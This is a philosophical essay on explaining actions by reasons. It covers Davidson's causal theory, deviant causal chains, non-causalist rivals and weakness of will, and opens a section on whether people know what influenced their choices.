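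Davidson also denies that any logical connection between wanting to do something and doing it rules out causation. "I wanted to turn on the light" does not entail "I turned on the light", because people often fail to do what they want. Even when two descriptions are logically connected, the events they describe can still be cause and effect, as in "The cause of the fire caused the fire", which is true by definition.

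Davidson's treatment of self-knowledge is less satisfying. He says that we may occasionally accept evidence that we were wrong about our reasons, but that "you usually have no evidence and make no observations." He also says that people can be convinced of a causal connection without direct inductive evidence. Someone who sees a stone break a window can be, but they have at least seen the stone. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, observes that Davidson has given no reason to think the two kinds of knowledge incompatible, but has not explained how the guest could know a cause of her own behaviour without observing anything.

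Speaks remarks that Davidson's main argument for causalism is the lack of a real alternative. The argument therefore loses its force if somebody can offer one.

### The climber who lets go

Davidson claimed in 1963 that a reason must cause the action it explains. He did not claim that this was sufficient, and his later essay "Freedom to Act" describes a case in which it isn't. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused him to loosen his grip, but he did not do it intentionally, and they were not his reason for doing it.

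In what philosophers call a deviant causal chain, a reason causes a person's behaviour, but the person doesn't do it for that reason. This can happen in everyday situations. A guest at a party might want to escape a man she is talking to and realise that spilling wine on his shoes would end the conversation. The thought shocks her so much that her hand shakes and she spills the wine. If he asks whether she did that to get rid of him, she can honestly say no, although her wish to get rid of him caused the spill.

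The obvious remedy is to require that reasons cause actions in the right way. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out what that way is. Speaks describes a modest response, which compares action with perception. To see a tree, a person must have an experience that the tree caused in the right way, and philosophers can leave the details to science. But Speaks asks whether Davidson's "because" is then any clearer than that of his opponents.

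A more ambitious causalist can add that in a simple movement, such as opening a hand, the reason has to keep guiding the movement while it happens. When people do something further through such movements, events also have to go according to their plan. This seems to fit the climber, because a man who was letting go on purpose could have tightened his grip again if his partner had suddenly found a foothold, whereas the unnerved man has lost control of his hand.

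Moya thinks the more basic problem is that Davidson treats justification and causation as two separate conditions. He compares acting for a reason with drawing a conclusion. A person who reasons well believes the conclusion because she sees that it follows from the premises. Likewise, Moya argues, someone acts for a reason only if she acts because she sees how the reason bears on the action. This condition excludes many accidents, but probably not the climber's, since he clearly sees how letting go would solve his problem and is unnerved by seeing it. Moya's account therefore seems to need the words "in the right way" as well.

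A desire can help cause an action in the ordinary way without being a reason for it. Asarnow (2021), in *Action and Rationalization*, describes someone who walks to the library to borrow a book and keeps to the sunny side of the street to avoid ice. If we count the walk as one event, both desires helped cause it, but the wish to avoid ice was not a reason for going to the library. Asarnow concludes that a causal theory must also say which description of the action each mental state makes sense of. Likewise, the guest might have left at nine to go to the shop, and gone out through the garden to avoid the man in the kitchen. Going to the shop would then be the true reason for leaving at nine, but a false explanation of the route.

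### Causes without strict laws

Davidson's opponents had assumed that causes require laws, and no law connects wanting bread with leaving a party. Davidson agreed that there are no strict laws of this kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his truism that a man who wants to eat an acorn omelette generally will if he has the opportunity and no other desire overrides. We can say in advance whether a body is falling in a vacuum, and how much to allow for air if it isn't, but not whether another desire will override the wish for an omelette. Often we find out only when the man orders something else, and we use his order to decide what he wanted. Davidson thought psychologists could not remove this difficulty by collecting more data, because we can attribute a desire to someone only as part of a whole set of beliefs and desires that makes him reasonably coherent.

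Yet Davidson also believed that wherever one event causes another, some strict law covers the two. He reconciled these claims with a theory he called anomalous monism:

1. Mental events, such as the guest's noticing the time, cause physical events, such as her body's moving towards the door.
2. If one event causes another, a strict law covers them under some description.
3. No strict law covers events described in psychological terms.
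4. So the mental event must also have a physical description, under which a strict law covers it.

The theory is a monism because it holds that every such mental event is also a physical event. It is anomalous ("without laws") because the laws are not stated in terms of beliefs or desires. On this theory, the guest's reason caused her to leave, but the law connecting the two events can be stated only by describing both in the language of physics.

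One problem is that her reason may seem to cause the action without its content making any difference. If a blue brick breaks a window, the brick's weight and speed matter and its colour doesn't. Critics say that in Davidson's theory the content of the guest's thought, that it was about a shop, is like the colour of the brick. Philosophers call a feature that accompanies a cause but has no effects of its own epiphenomenal. Moya argues that the theory faces this problem because the descriptions that make an action reasonable play no part in the laws that connect it to its cause.

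Davidson replied that events cause other events however we describe them, so it is a mistake to ask whether an event was a cause under its mental or its physical description. Hutto argues in *A cause for concern* (1999) that the reading of this reply that keeps Davidson's theory stable also prevents the theory from explaining how reasons connect with actions. This objection matters for judging self-reports because the guest means that the thought of the shop sent her home, not just that some event in her head did.

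The host can still give that thought a role by imagining how the evening would have gone without it, or by comparing probabilities, as Weber did. Neither method needs a strict law. A critic can ask what in the guest's brain makes the results true, but the host can use them without knowing the answer.

### Purposes instead of causes

Several non-causalists have responded to Davidson's challenge. Capraru's *Why are people often rational?* explains their answers with the case of Amelie, who could travel to Chicago to meet Carol or to meet Steve, but goes only to meet Carol. Carl Ginet holds that meeting Carol is her reason because, as she travels, she intends to meet Carol by travelling, whether or not that intention causes her to travel. George Wilson and Scott Sehon hold that her reason is the purpose at which her journey is directed, and that being directed at a purpose cannot be reduced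 to having a certain cause.

Capraru is a causalist, but he concedes that these proposals meet the challenge as Davidson set it, because each picks out one reason from several. He notes that they differ in how far they reject causation. Ginet's account concerns only free actions. Wilson suggested that reasons may well cause actions, and mainly denied that this is what we mean when we explain an action by a reason.

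Lilian O'Brien takes a similar view in "Action explanation and its presuppositions". She accepts that actions have causes but denies that we explain them causally when we give reasons. On this view, the host and the guest both assume that something in the guest's mind led her to leave, and the host is asking what made leaving seem sensible to her. This may well describe their conversation accurately, but an answer can fail when an assumption behind it is false, so the guest's report still depends on facts about causes.

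Ginet's proposal has trouble with a guest who forms a new intention as she is leaving. She gets up because she can't bear any more talk about worktops. As she does so, she remembers the bread and intends that by leaving now she will reach the shop. Because this intention accompanies her departure, Ginet's account seems to count reaching the shop as a reason for it. A causalist would say that the intention explains where she went next, but not why she got up.

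### The reason that makes the most sense

D'Oro thinks that when her partner wondered why she had gone to Dublin, he was asking which reason made most sense of the trip, given the kind of person she is. She doesn't look for a purpose or an intention. In her other example, Maria cycles to work, which would help her lose weight and is better for the environment than driving. If Maria belongs to the Green Party, recycles religiously and switches everything off at night, we may reasonably conclude that she cycles for the environment. Being told that her real reason is whichever one caused her to cycle would not help us choose between the two reasons.

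Hutto also complains that causalism does not explain how we determine the reasons for which we act. This is a fair criticism of causalism as a method. Davidson offers no way to find the operative reason, and the host who becomes a causalist learns nothing new about the guest. But the philosopher Alfred Mele, whose reply D'Oro discusses, says that causalists are answering a different question. They want to know what makes it true that Maria cycles for the environment, even if nobody can ever find out that she does. Mele objects that D'Oro treats real people like characters in a novel, who have no thoughts beyond what a reader can find in the text.

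D'Oro grants that people have psychological processes, but argues that these processes are irrelevant here because a reason explains an action by showing it to be rational, and no description of a process can do that. In her view, a causalist who appeals to causes to decide between two reasons is like an umpire who settles a tied set of tennis by having the players play football.

Capraru objects that if the reason that makes the most sense were always the real one, we would be far more rational than we are. He adds that, on this view, two observers who knew different things about a person could each be right to attribute a different motive, which would be a problem for a court. The guest's case presents a simpler problem. She may be a careful housekeeper who has left many parties to shop, but tonight she leaves only because she is bored. Everything the host knows about her suggests that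 she left to shop. If she then says, "Actually, I was bored," the host would surely take this as a correction, not as a less satisfactory interpretation. Her character therefore seems to be evidence of her reason, not what makes it her reason.

### When each reason would have been enough

D'Oro also uses counterfactuals. Her nine-year-old would not have come to the supermarket without the promise of a magazine, so she infers that the child came for the magazine. She admits that this method sometimes fails, and that her account gives no answer when two reasons fit equally well. She doesn't think this is a reason to abandon the account, since a utilitarian also has no answer when two actions would produce equal happiness.

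Megan Fritts, whose work Capraru discusses, also relies on counterfactuals. She considers a woman who tells everybody, including herself, that she is going to the egg stand because she needs eggs for omelettes, when in fact she is going because she has a crush on the seller. Fritts argues that the crush makes a difference, even though it seems the woman would have gone for the eggs anyway if she had known the seller was away. On Fritts's view, the omelettes were not motivating her, so if the seller were absent and nothing else changed, she would stay at home.

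Capraru answers with his own case, in which he goes to the supermarket because avocados are cheaper on Thursdays. He is also running out of yogurt, but he never thinks of it. If he had heard that the discount had been cancelled, he would have consulted his checklist, noticed the yogurt and gone anyway. So his trip doesn't depend on the discount, but the cheaper avocados are plainly his reason for going. We can see this by looking at what goes through his mind. He never considers the yogurt, so it can't be his motivating reason.

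It is harder to decide which reason the guest acted on when she has considered both the shop and the boredom, and either would have been enough to make her leave. The philosopher George Botterill doubts Davidson's assumption that we can always say she acted on one and not the other. He regards giving a reason as a contrastive explanation, an account of why someone did one thing rather than another. If the host asks why she left rather than stayed, either reason answers the question. The guest may sincerely say that she left because of the shop and not the boredom, but Botterill argues that she is then reporting her conscious reasoning, and that this gives her no authority about the mechanism that made her leave.

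Causalists can accept that both reasons may have contributed, in which case the guest would be wrong only if she said that the shop was her sole reason. Davidson's argument requires only that people sometimes have a reason to do something and do it, but act entirely for a different reason. There seem to be plenty of such cases in everyday life.

### Why people so often do what they have reason to do

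Capraru thinks non-causalists have met Davidson's challenge, so he offers causalists a different argument. People often do what they have reason to do, so if we know what someone wants and believes, we can predict her behaviour far better than by chance. This is unsurprising if reasons cause actions, but otherwise looks like an enormous coincidence.

Capraru considers several replies. A non-causalist might say that something else causes both the reasons and the actions. Capraru grants that this would explain the correlation, but nobody has yet identified such a cause. Another might say that intentions cause actions and that we form our intentions in the light of our reasons. Capraru asks what "in the light of" means. If it means that reasons cause intentions, then reasons still cause actions, by way of intentions. A third might say that we invent reasons afterwards to suit what people did.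 That would explain why reasons fit past actions, but not why they help us predict future ones.

Unlike Davidson's argument, this one doesn't require that we can identify the operative reason. But it supports only a claim about people in general. Even if reasons usually cause the actions they favour, boredom may have caused a particular departure. Capraru also leaves open whether we mean anything causal when we give a reason. He argues only that causation connects our reasons with what we do.

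### When the guest's answer would be false

The guest may sincerely say that she left to reach the shop. For a causalist, her answer is still false if her wish for bread and her belief about the closing time played no part in making her leave, however good a reason they gave her. It is also false if they made her leave only by a deviant route, for instance by making her so anxious that she fled the room. The host can look for evidence of either possibility in what she did just before she got up and in how she has behaved at other parties, though neither source would be conclusive.

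Suppose a woman says she left in order to go to the shop. For Wilson and Sehon, her answer is false if that was not her purpose in leaving. The best evidence is what she did once she had a chance to pursue that purpose. She was probably heading for the shop if she found the usual road closed and hurried round by another, but probably not if she walked past the shop's open door and went home to bed, unless she forgot or changed her mind. Ginet would ask what she intended as she left. Her own word carries a good deal of weight on that question, though her behaviour can still count against it.

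D'Oro would call the answer false if another reason made better sense of the departure, given everything we know about the guest. To judge this, the host would consider her habits, her tastes and what she would have done in other circumstances. If the shop and the boredom made equally good sense of her departure, the host could not use D'Oro's method to determine which was her reason, and would have no grounds for telling her she was wrong.

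In practice, causalists and non-causalists would look at much the same evidence. They disagree about cases like the guest who says she left to buy bread. She intends to reach the shop, walks straight there and buys the bread, but she would not have got up if the man she was with had been better company. A non-causalist can accept her explanation because going to the shop was what she was doing, but a causalist has to ask whether the thought of the shop helped cause her to get up, and the guest may not be able to tell.

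## What explains an action that the agent admits was irrational?

The guest who left the party gave a reason that made her departure look sensible, but people sometimes explain themselves without offering such a reason. For example, a woman who has decided to give up smoking lights a cigarette outside her office. When a colleague asks why, she says, "I know I shouldn't, and I have no good reason." Philosophers call it akrasia, or weakness of will, when someone intentionally does one thing while judging that another would be better.

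A smoker who admits that smoking went against her own judgement needn't mean that she smoked for no reason. Summers remarks that when people say of someone who went for a walk, "No reason: she just felt like it", they probably deny only that she had a better reason than feeling like it. The smoker could add that the cigarette calmed her. Taken literally, this describes an effect of smoking, which she might not have expected. But if she means that she lit it to calm down, she is reporting her motivating reason.

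A smoker's wish to calm down helps explain why she smoked. Her admission that smoking was irrational only makes the action more puzzling, because someone who thinks she shouldn't smoke would normally leave the packet alone. Her colleague already understands why people like cigarettes, but he wants to know why she smoked even though she thought it would be better not to.

### Summers's dilemma

Summers argues that this question may have no good answer. He calls an action irrational when the state of mind that causes it seriously conflicts with the person's other beliefs, desires or goals. He distinguishes this from a bad decision. Taking only *War and Peace* on holiday would be a bad decision for him, because he doesn't enjoy Russian novels and would soon want to read something else. But taking only the Russian edition would be irrational, because he wants a book to read and can't read Russian.

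Summers says we can explain an apparently irrational action by citing either the person's reason or a mechanism that produced the behaviour, and he gives examples of both.

| Action | A reason | A mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Eating a fourth piece of cake | It tasted good | One part of the brain failed to restrain another |
| Staying indoors because of agoraphobia | Going out might bring on a panic attack | An overactive amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear |
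| Smoking | It calms the nerves | The balance of dopamine receptors in the brain |

If we cite the reason, the action looks like a decision, though possibly a bad one. The agoraphobic may overestimate the risk of a panic attack, and the smoker may be wrong to think that calm nerves are worth the damage to her health. But people who weigh their reasons badly aren't acting against their own judgement. If we cite the mechanism instead, we explain why a body moved, but we no longer seem to be explaining something a person did.

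To make the second point, Summers imagines that he is unconscious and a machine lifts him into a sitting position. The machine explains why he sat up, even if, before falling asleep, he had wanted to sit up. If something in the smoker's brain moved her hand in this way, her wish to calm down would not explain the movement either. The movement would not be an action, so it could not be an irrational one.

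In a harder case, a hypnotist has made a man want to sit up whenever he hears a bell. The bell rings, the man feels like sitting up, and he decides to get some water. His desire explains why he sits up, but Summers thinks the hypnosis explains it better, because it distinguishes this from ordinary sitting up. He compares this with addiction. An addict who gets up to fetch a drug wants the drug, but mentioning only that desire makes the action sound like a whim.

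### Schroeder and the reward system

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder has proposed a more detailed mechanism, which Summers uses to test the dilemma. The brain's dopamine system registers how rewarding things and actions are. Schroeder suggests that an addictive drug changes this system so that it registers the drug as more rewarding than it otherwise would, but doesn't change the addict's opinion of the drug. As a result, she responds to the drug as if it were more rewarding than many other things in her life, without believing that it is.

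Summers sees two ways to understand this proposal. The altered reward system may give the addict new reasons, for instance by making withdrawal from cocaine so unpleasant that she takes more to avoid it. Taking cocaine is then like taking a medicine with bad side effects. It may be a poor choice, but it involves no inner conflict. Alternatively, the reward system may make her take the drug whatever she thinks. In that case it works like the machine that sat Summers up. All her states of mind may favour abstaining, but something physical overrides them.

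A defender of Schroeder might say that a desire, rather than a physical force, overrides the addict's judgement. Summers replies that a truly irresistible desire would work just as a physical force does, since it could move the addict even while she begged herself to stop. He also thinks almost nobody believes in such desires. People who talk of overwhelming cravings probably mean that resisting would be very painful, which is a strong reason to give in, so the explanation is again that the addict made a bad decision.

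A third possibility is that the drug might make a desire much stronger without making it irresistible or changing the addict's view of how much it should count. To see whether this would solve the problem, we need to know how a desire can be strong when the person who has it thinks it unimportant.

### Two kinds of judgement

Davidson first took up akrasia in an essay of 1969, "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?". Berkich (2006), in *On Two Solutions to Akrasia*, sets out his definition, on which someone acts akratically if she does something intentionally, believes that she could do something else, and judges that, all things considered, the other thing would be better. The action needn't be immoral. Davidson thought such actions plainly happen, but they seem to conflict with two principles that he also found hard to deny:

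1. If someone wants to do x more than y, and believes she is free to do either, she will do x if she does either of them intentionally.
2. If someone judges that x would be better than y, she wants to do x more than y.

The smoker judges that it would be better not to smoke. The second principle implies that she wants to refrain more than she wants to smoke. The first then implies that she will refrain if she intentionally does either, yet she is smoking.

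Davidson's solution depends on what kind of judgement she has made. A single consideration supports only a conditional judgement, such as "in so far as smoking would calm me, it is better to smoke". This can be true together with "in so far as smoking damages my lungs, it is better not to". Similarly, a patient's age may make recovery likely while her scan makes it unlikely, and a doctor cannot conclude from either alone whether she will recover.

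Davidson held that an all-things-considered judgement is also conditional, though it takes account of every consideration the agent thinks relevant. The smoker judges that, in the light of all her reasons, it is better not to smoke. The second principle is about outright judgements, such as "it is better not to smoke", which don't mention reasons. She hasn't made that judgement, so neither principle rules out what she does. Li (2014), in *Davidson on Actions*, describes the akratic agent as drawing an outright judgement from a competing consideration. The smoker concludes from the calming effect of smoking that "it is better to smoke".

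The agent has violated what Davidson calls the principle of continence, which requires people to perform the action they judge best given all the available relevant reasons, but she has not contradicted herself. She has made the same kind of mistake as a doctor who sees that the evidence as a whole points to a poor outcome but predicts recovery from the patient's age alone.

Davidson's solution seems to require the smoker to judge outright that smoking is better, which is the opposite of what she says. This is less of a problem than it looks, because Davidson came to think that an intention is itself a judgement of this kind, so her intention to smoke is her outright judgement in favour of smoking, whether or not she would put it into words. But Berkich points out that the solution also rules out what David Pears calls last-ditch akrasia, in which someone judges outright that it would be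 better not to smoke and smokes anyway. "I know I shouldn't" sounds a lot like that judgement. Tenenbaum reports in *Akrasia and Irrationality* that many philosophers reject Davidson's claim that weak-willed people judge their own action to be better.

Even if Davidson is right, he has shown only that the smoker's action is possible. Her colleague wanted to know why she did it.

### The man who went back for the branch

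In his later essay "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982), collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Davidson tries to explain what causes such actions. He first rejects some older accounts. Socrates held in Plato's *Protagoras* that nobody who believes a better course is open to him will continue on his present one (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Weakness of Will*). If so, the smoker must really think that smoking is best. The account at the other extreme is that an alien passion overpowers the person's will, as when Medea begs her own hand not to kill her children. But then the smoker isn't acting intentionally. Aristotle suggested that the akratic agent loses active awareness of part of what she knows, but the smoker knows what she is doing.

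Davidson adapts his main example from Freud. A man walking in a park trips over a branch on the path. He thinks it may hurt someone, so he throws it into a hedge. On the tram home it occurs to him that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge and still be dangerous. He gets off, goes back to the park and puts the branch where he found it. Apart from tripping, he has so far done everything for a reason.

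Davidson then adds that the man has also judged that the time and trouble of going back outweigh the danger. He goes back anyway. We can still give his reason, which is that he wanted to remove a danger. But that reason alone doesn't explain why he didn't stay on the tram when he thought it better to stay.

According to Davidson, the desire to move the branch affects the man's decision twice. It is first a reason to go back, but the reasons against going back outweigh it. The man also holds the principle that he should act on his overall judgement, so he ought to stay in his seat. But the desire then makes him ignore the principle.

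Davidson grants that the man has a motive for ignoring the principle that people should act on their overall judgement, since ignoring it lets him do what he wants. But his desire is not a reason *against* the principle. Similarly, a bribe gives a referee a motive for ignoring the offside rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is flawed or that the goal was onside. The danger from the branch has no bearing on the principle either, and the man has already taken it into account in reaching his overall judgement. When his desire affects the decision a second time, it causes his action without giving it any further support.

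Wishful thinking has the same structure. Davidson describes a young man who very much wants to have shapely calves, and this wish causes him to believe that he has them. The wish gives him a reason to want to hold the belief, which would please him, but no reason to think it true.

The smoker fits this pattern. She took her wish to calm down into account when she decided that smoking wasn't worth it. As she reaches for the packet, the same wish leads her to disregard that decision. She needn't have forgotten or repressed anything. Davidson says that in the standard case the akratic agent knows what he is doing and why, and "acknowledges his own irrationality".

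The smoker must, however, accept the principle she ignores, that she should act on her overall judgement. If she didn't, Davidson says, we could simply explain that her desire for a cigarette was stronger than her desire to do what she thought best. In a later essay in the same book, he argues that everyone with beliefs and intentions accepts the principle, because we couldn't interpret someone as having them if she didn't mostly reason in accordance with it. The smoker's case doesn't depend on that large claim. She says she shouldn't be smoking, which suggests that she accepts the principle.

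### Whether the mind has to be divided

Davidson thought this explanation raised a further problem, which closely resembles Summers's dilemma. If we describe the cause of the man's lapse as a blind force, his behaviour is no more irrational than the path of a falling stone. If we describe it as a state of mind, we expect it to explain his behaviour as states of mind normally do, by being a reason for it, and the lapse becomes "a concealed form of rationality".

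He looked for a way one state of mind could cause another without being a reason for it, and found an obvious case involving two people. Suppose you want a neighbour to come into your garden, so you grow a beautiful flower there. The neighbour sees it, wants a closer look and comes in. Your wish caused the visit, but it was not the neighbour's reason for visiting, and the neighbour may not even have known about it.

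Davidson suggested that something similar happens within one person. A mind may contain two or more partly independent structures of beliefs and desires, each fairly consistent within itself. In the smoker, her beliefs about lungs and money would belong to a structure that supports not smoking. Her wish to calm down and her belief that a cigarette will help would belong to a second structure that supports smoking. The second can act on the first as a mere cause, as the gardener acts on the neighbour. Davidson didn't think these structures were little people, and he allowed them to overlap, so the same belief might belong to both.

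Amen's *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* reports an objection from the philosopher John Heil, who imagines insulting someone called Wayne against his own better judgement. Heil ranks his desire to insult Wayne low when he considers what to do. But the desire has "motivational clout disproportionate to my assessment of it", so he forms the intention to insult Wayne and acts on it. Heil sees no need to divide the mind to explain this.

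Amen replies that Heil has described akrasia without explaining what is irrational about it. An intention doesn't contradict a conditional judgement that something else would be better. The contradiction appears only when we add the principle of continence, which the agent also accepts. Amen argues that the principle and the intention must be kept apart, because if one undivided mind held them together, we would have to attribute an open contradiction to it, and we can't make sense of anyone who believes one.

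This defence works only if an intention is a judgement that can contradict a principle. A driver who accepts the speed limit but breaks it doesn't seem to believe two contradictory things. If the smoker's intention is like the driver's, she has no contradictory judgements for Heil's account to keep in separate parts of the mind. She is irrational because she doesn't do what she thinks she should.

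Henden, in *Weakness of Will and Divisions of the Mind*, also thinks Davidson drew the wrong lesson from the garden example. The gardener's wish brings the neighbour in indirectly, by way of the flower. Similarly, the smoker's desire may lead her to smoke by making her ignore her principle. This requires several steps between the desire and the action, but they can all take place in one mind. Davidson mentions someone who remembers a name by humming a tune. The humming causes the memory without being a reason for it, and nobody would divide the mind to explain that.

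Henden adds that Davidson's problem depends on an ambiguity in the word "reason". A reason may justify an action in the agent's own view, or it may only motivate her. If every reason had to justify the action in this way, giving the smoker's reason would present her as rational. But a reason can motivate her even if she thinks it too weak to justify smoking. We can say that she smoked to calm down without implying that she thought this was worth it.

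Henden seems right about this, and the idea of a divided mind adds little. Saying that part of the smoker's mind controlled her is only a more mysterious way of saying that her strongest desire differed from her judgement. Davidson conceded that the division leaves much to explain, including how the double structure arose and how it leads to the action. But Heil's simpler account is also incomplete, because it doesn't explain why the smoker's desire was so much stronger than she thought it should be.

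Henden doubts that all cases have the same explanation, and describes three mechanisms that may work alone or together. The first is salience. Someone who has decided not to have another drink may notice how calming a glass of wine would be, and her desire for it may grow although her opinion of it stays the same. The second is a bias towards rewards that come soon. The third is discomfort caused by mental conflict. A long-time smoker trying to quit may find being torn over an offered cigarette so unpleasant that she takes it to end the tension. She may tell herself that one cigarette can't matter while realising how hollow this sounds.

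### Akrasia as a familiar kind of conduct

Akrasia troubled Davidson because he thought we understand people's actions by seeing them as rational. Turner argues that it was no problem for Weber, who saw giving in to temptation as a familiar type of conduct, like an outburst of anger. The smoker's colleague recognises it as soon as she speaks. He could compare her with an ideally rational smoker, as Weber compared frightened traders with calm ones, but he doesn't need to do so to understand her.

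Weber, as Turner reads him, also thought that whether something is an action is a matter of degree, which we settle by looking at the facts. A man who finds a lit cigarette in his hand and can't remember lighting it has hardly acted at all, whereas someone who walks to the shop in the rain, compares prices and comes back with a packet has clearly acted. Many cases of smoking fall somewhere in between. Weber accepted that reasons and biological causes often produce conduct together.

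This weakens Summers's dilemma, because its second half assumes that once we cite a mechanism, we are no longer explaining an action. If there are degrees, a mechanism can contribute to something that is still largely an action. Summers ends by suggesting something similar: perhaps only ideal actions come from a choice made for reasons, while irrational ones are actions in a looser sense, somewhere between a reflex and a choice. He isn't sure that this will work.

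Treating akratic actions as borderline or reflex-like can't be the whole solution, because some are as deliberate as any other action. Davidson's man in the park gets off the tram, finds the right hedge and carries the branch back to the path, all against his own judgement.

Recognising the type of action is not enough either. In Weber's terms, "she gave in to temptation" makes her conduct adequate at the level of meaning. For causal adequacy, we also need to know from experience that people in her condition usually give in. Many people who have decided to quit get through the morning without a cigarette, so the colleague still doesn't know why she smoked. Turner thinks Weber and Davidson were closer than they appear, since Davidson also accepted that biology and reasons produce action together.

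### Whether she really thought she shouldn't

All this assumes that the smoker judged it better not to smoke, and Tenenbaum asks what entitles us to believe that. The smoker's saying so is some evidence for it, but the fact that she smoked is some evidence against it. Perhaps she changed her mind as she lit the cigarette and changed it back afterwards. In that case she would not have acted against the judgement she held at the time, and her admission would really be a statement of regret.

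Tenenbaum considers research by the psychologist George Ainslie that might support this interpretation. Ainslie found that the value people give to a reward rises very steeply as the reward gets close. A common formula for this divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Suppose that a cigarette on Friday has a value of 4 for the smoker, an easy run on Sunday has a value of 10, and she can't have both. On Monday the cigarette is four days away and worth 4/5, or 0.8, while the run is six days away and worth 10/7, or about 1.4, so she prefers the run. On Friday the cigarette is worth 4 and the run is worth 10/3, or about 3.3, so she prefers the cigarette. If her rewards lost the same fraction of their value with each day of delay, her preference would never reverse.

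If her judgement changes whenever her preference does, on Friday she thinks it better to smoke and acts on that judgement. But Tenenbaum doubts that a change of judgement always makes better sense of people's actions than akrasia does. He describes a divorce lawyer whose famous client has told him embarrassing stories about her marriage. The lawyer knows that repeating them would be unfair to her and could end his career, and he has often resisted the temptation. One evening, at a party where everyone is gossiping, he tells one of the stories and immediately regrets it.

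If the lawyer had changed his mind, he would have given up a well-founded, long-held judgement for reasons he knew to be bad, without learning anything new, and then returned to it a moment later. That would be at least as irrational as acting against his judgement. Tenenbaum concludes that it is simpler to say he acted against it.

The same considerations apply to the smoker who says "I know I shouldn't." We have good grounds for believing her if she had thought carefully about quitting, turned down cigarettes all week and poured water over the rest of the packet afterwards. If she says it only because her colleague disapproves of smoking, she may just be being polite.

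Breaking a resolution doesn't by itself make the smoker's action irrational either. The philosopher Richard Holton thinks weakness of will is giving in to a temptation by abandoning an intention formed to resist it. Tenenbaum replies with the case of a man with anorexic tendencies who has resolved never to eat dessert. When offered one, he decides that he should enjoy himself more, and eats it. He has broken his resolution for a good reason. So when the smoker tells her colleague "I know I shouldn't", she admits to acting against her own judgement, which she wouldn't do by saying only "I said I'd quit".

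Radoilska (2023), in *Is Grit Irrational for Akratic Agents?*, argues that akratic agents typically rationalise what they do and don't recognise it as irrational. They see their behaviour as a series of separate actions, each with its own purpose, carried out in circumstances that happen to be difficult. One of her examples is Mr Miller, a retired chief executive who drinks heavily. While he was working, he attributed his daily drinking to stress and socialising. He later accepted treatment with a drug that makes people feel ill if they drink, but stopped taking it a month before he retired so that he could enjoy his farewell party. He was sure that he would have no trouble with alcohol once he had left his stressful job. He drank at the party and was soon drinking heavily again.

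Each of Mr Miller's reasons makes sense for the occasion, and he may have acted on it, so nobody can see what is wrong from one occasion alone. His case shows how a true report of a motivating reason can mislead. It can't show how common this is, because he is a fictional patient, although Radoilska based him on a psychiatrist's long clinical experience. A smoker who says "It's been a dreadful day and I needed to calm down" may be right about this cigarette. But if she said the same yesterday, when the day was pleasant, the dreadful day doesn't explain why she keeps smoking.

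### A reason for smoking and a cause of the lapse

Heil's and Henden's objections to the divided mind suggest a two-part answer. The smoker's reason, that she wanted to calm down, explains why she smoked. Something that was no reason to smoke, such as the sight of the packet or the effect of nicotine on her reward system, explains why she smoked against her judgement. It made her desire stronger than she thought was justified.

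Although she had a reason for her action, it was not merely a bad decision, because she thought that calming down wasn't worth the harm. If she had merely decided badly, she would have wrongly thought that it was. Summers is right that her reason alone doesn't reveal any irrationality, but we can also cite her judgement, and her admission is evidence of it.

Smoking is still an action when nicotine causes it. The machine sat Summers up without involving his desires, but nicotine can work by strengthening a desire that the smoker then acts on, a possibility that Summers's two readings of Schroeder left out. The smoker can also adjust what she does, which an unconscious man in a machine can't. She shields the flame from the wind, and if the lighter is empty she asks someone for a match. She would presumably put the cigarette out if her colleague said he had asthma.

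The two parts also explain different things. Suppose that on some days she leaves the packet on her desk, and on others she puts it in the top drawer. She is equally tense every day, and equally convinced that she shouldn't smoke, but she smokes only when she can see the packet. Her wish to calm down explains why she lights a cigarette rather than, say, eating an apple, but not why she smokes only on some days, because she has that wish on all of them. The sight of the packet explains the difference, though she wouldn't think it counts in favour of smoking.

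Together, the two explanations can explain the action *as irrational*, although Summers could object that we have only combined two explanations that each fail to do so. An action is irrational because of how it relates to a judgement. We explain why a train was late by explaining why it arrived at ten past, given that it was due on the hour, and we don't need a special kind of cause that produces lateness. In the same way, we can explain why the smoker acted irrationally by explaining why her desire prevailed, given what she had judged. Akrasia is more complicated in that her judgement normally influences what she does, so a full explanation would include why it had too little influence this time. That is a further question about causes, and no dilemma prevents us from answering it.

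Bayne (2003) raises a different worry in *A Critique of Davidson on Weakness of the Will*. If something other than her reasoning causes the akratic agent to act, and she has no control over it, she may be free only in a weak sense. Bayne doesn't regard this objection as fatal, and in most cases of smoking it isn't, because seeing a packet doesn't make anyone smoke in the way that the machine makes a body sit up. But the objection gets stronger as the craving grows. If a smoker would light up even though cigarettes no longer calmed her, and no matter what she was offered not to, her reason would make no difference. The first part of the answer would then no longer apply, and only a mechanism would be left, as Summers predicted. The two-part answer therefore escapes his dilemma for ordinary weakness of will, but perhaps not for the most extreme compulsion, which is the kind of case he set out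 to discuss.

Explaining the lapse by the strength of her desire can also be empty. If our only evidence that the desire was too strong is that she smoked, we have only redescribed the lapse. The days with the packet in the drawer provide independent evidence, because they show what happens when the supposed cause is missing. The smoker's own reply provides no such evidence. She can tell her colleague what she wanted and what she thought she ought to do, but she may never have noticed that she smokes more when the packet is on the desk, though he may have noticed if he sits opposite her.

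## Do people know what influenced their choices?

The social psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people are often unaware of what influences them. They reviewed earlier experiments, added several small ones of their own, and concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues called the article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but complained that no research programme had continued its work.

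### The pair on the right

The best-known of these experiments grew out of Nisbett and Wilson's failed attempt to influence shoppers by changing how garments smelled, during which they noticed that the order of the garments seemed to matter. In one study, presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most almost four times as often as the left-most. Another 378 people judged four nightgowns, which did differ, and also favoured the right-hand end.

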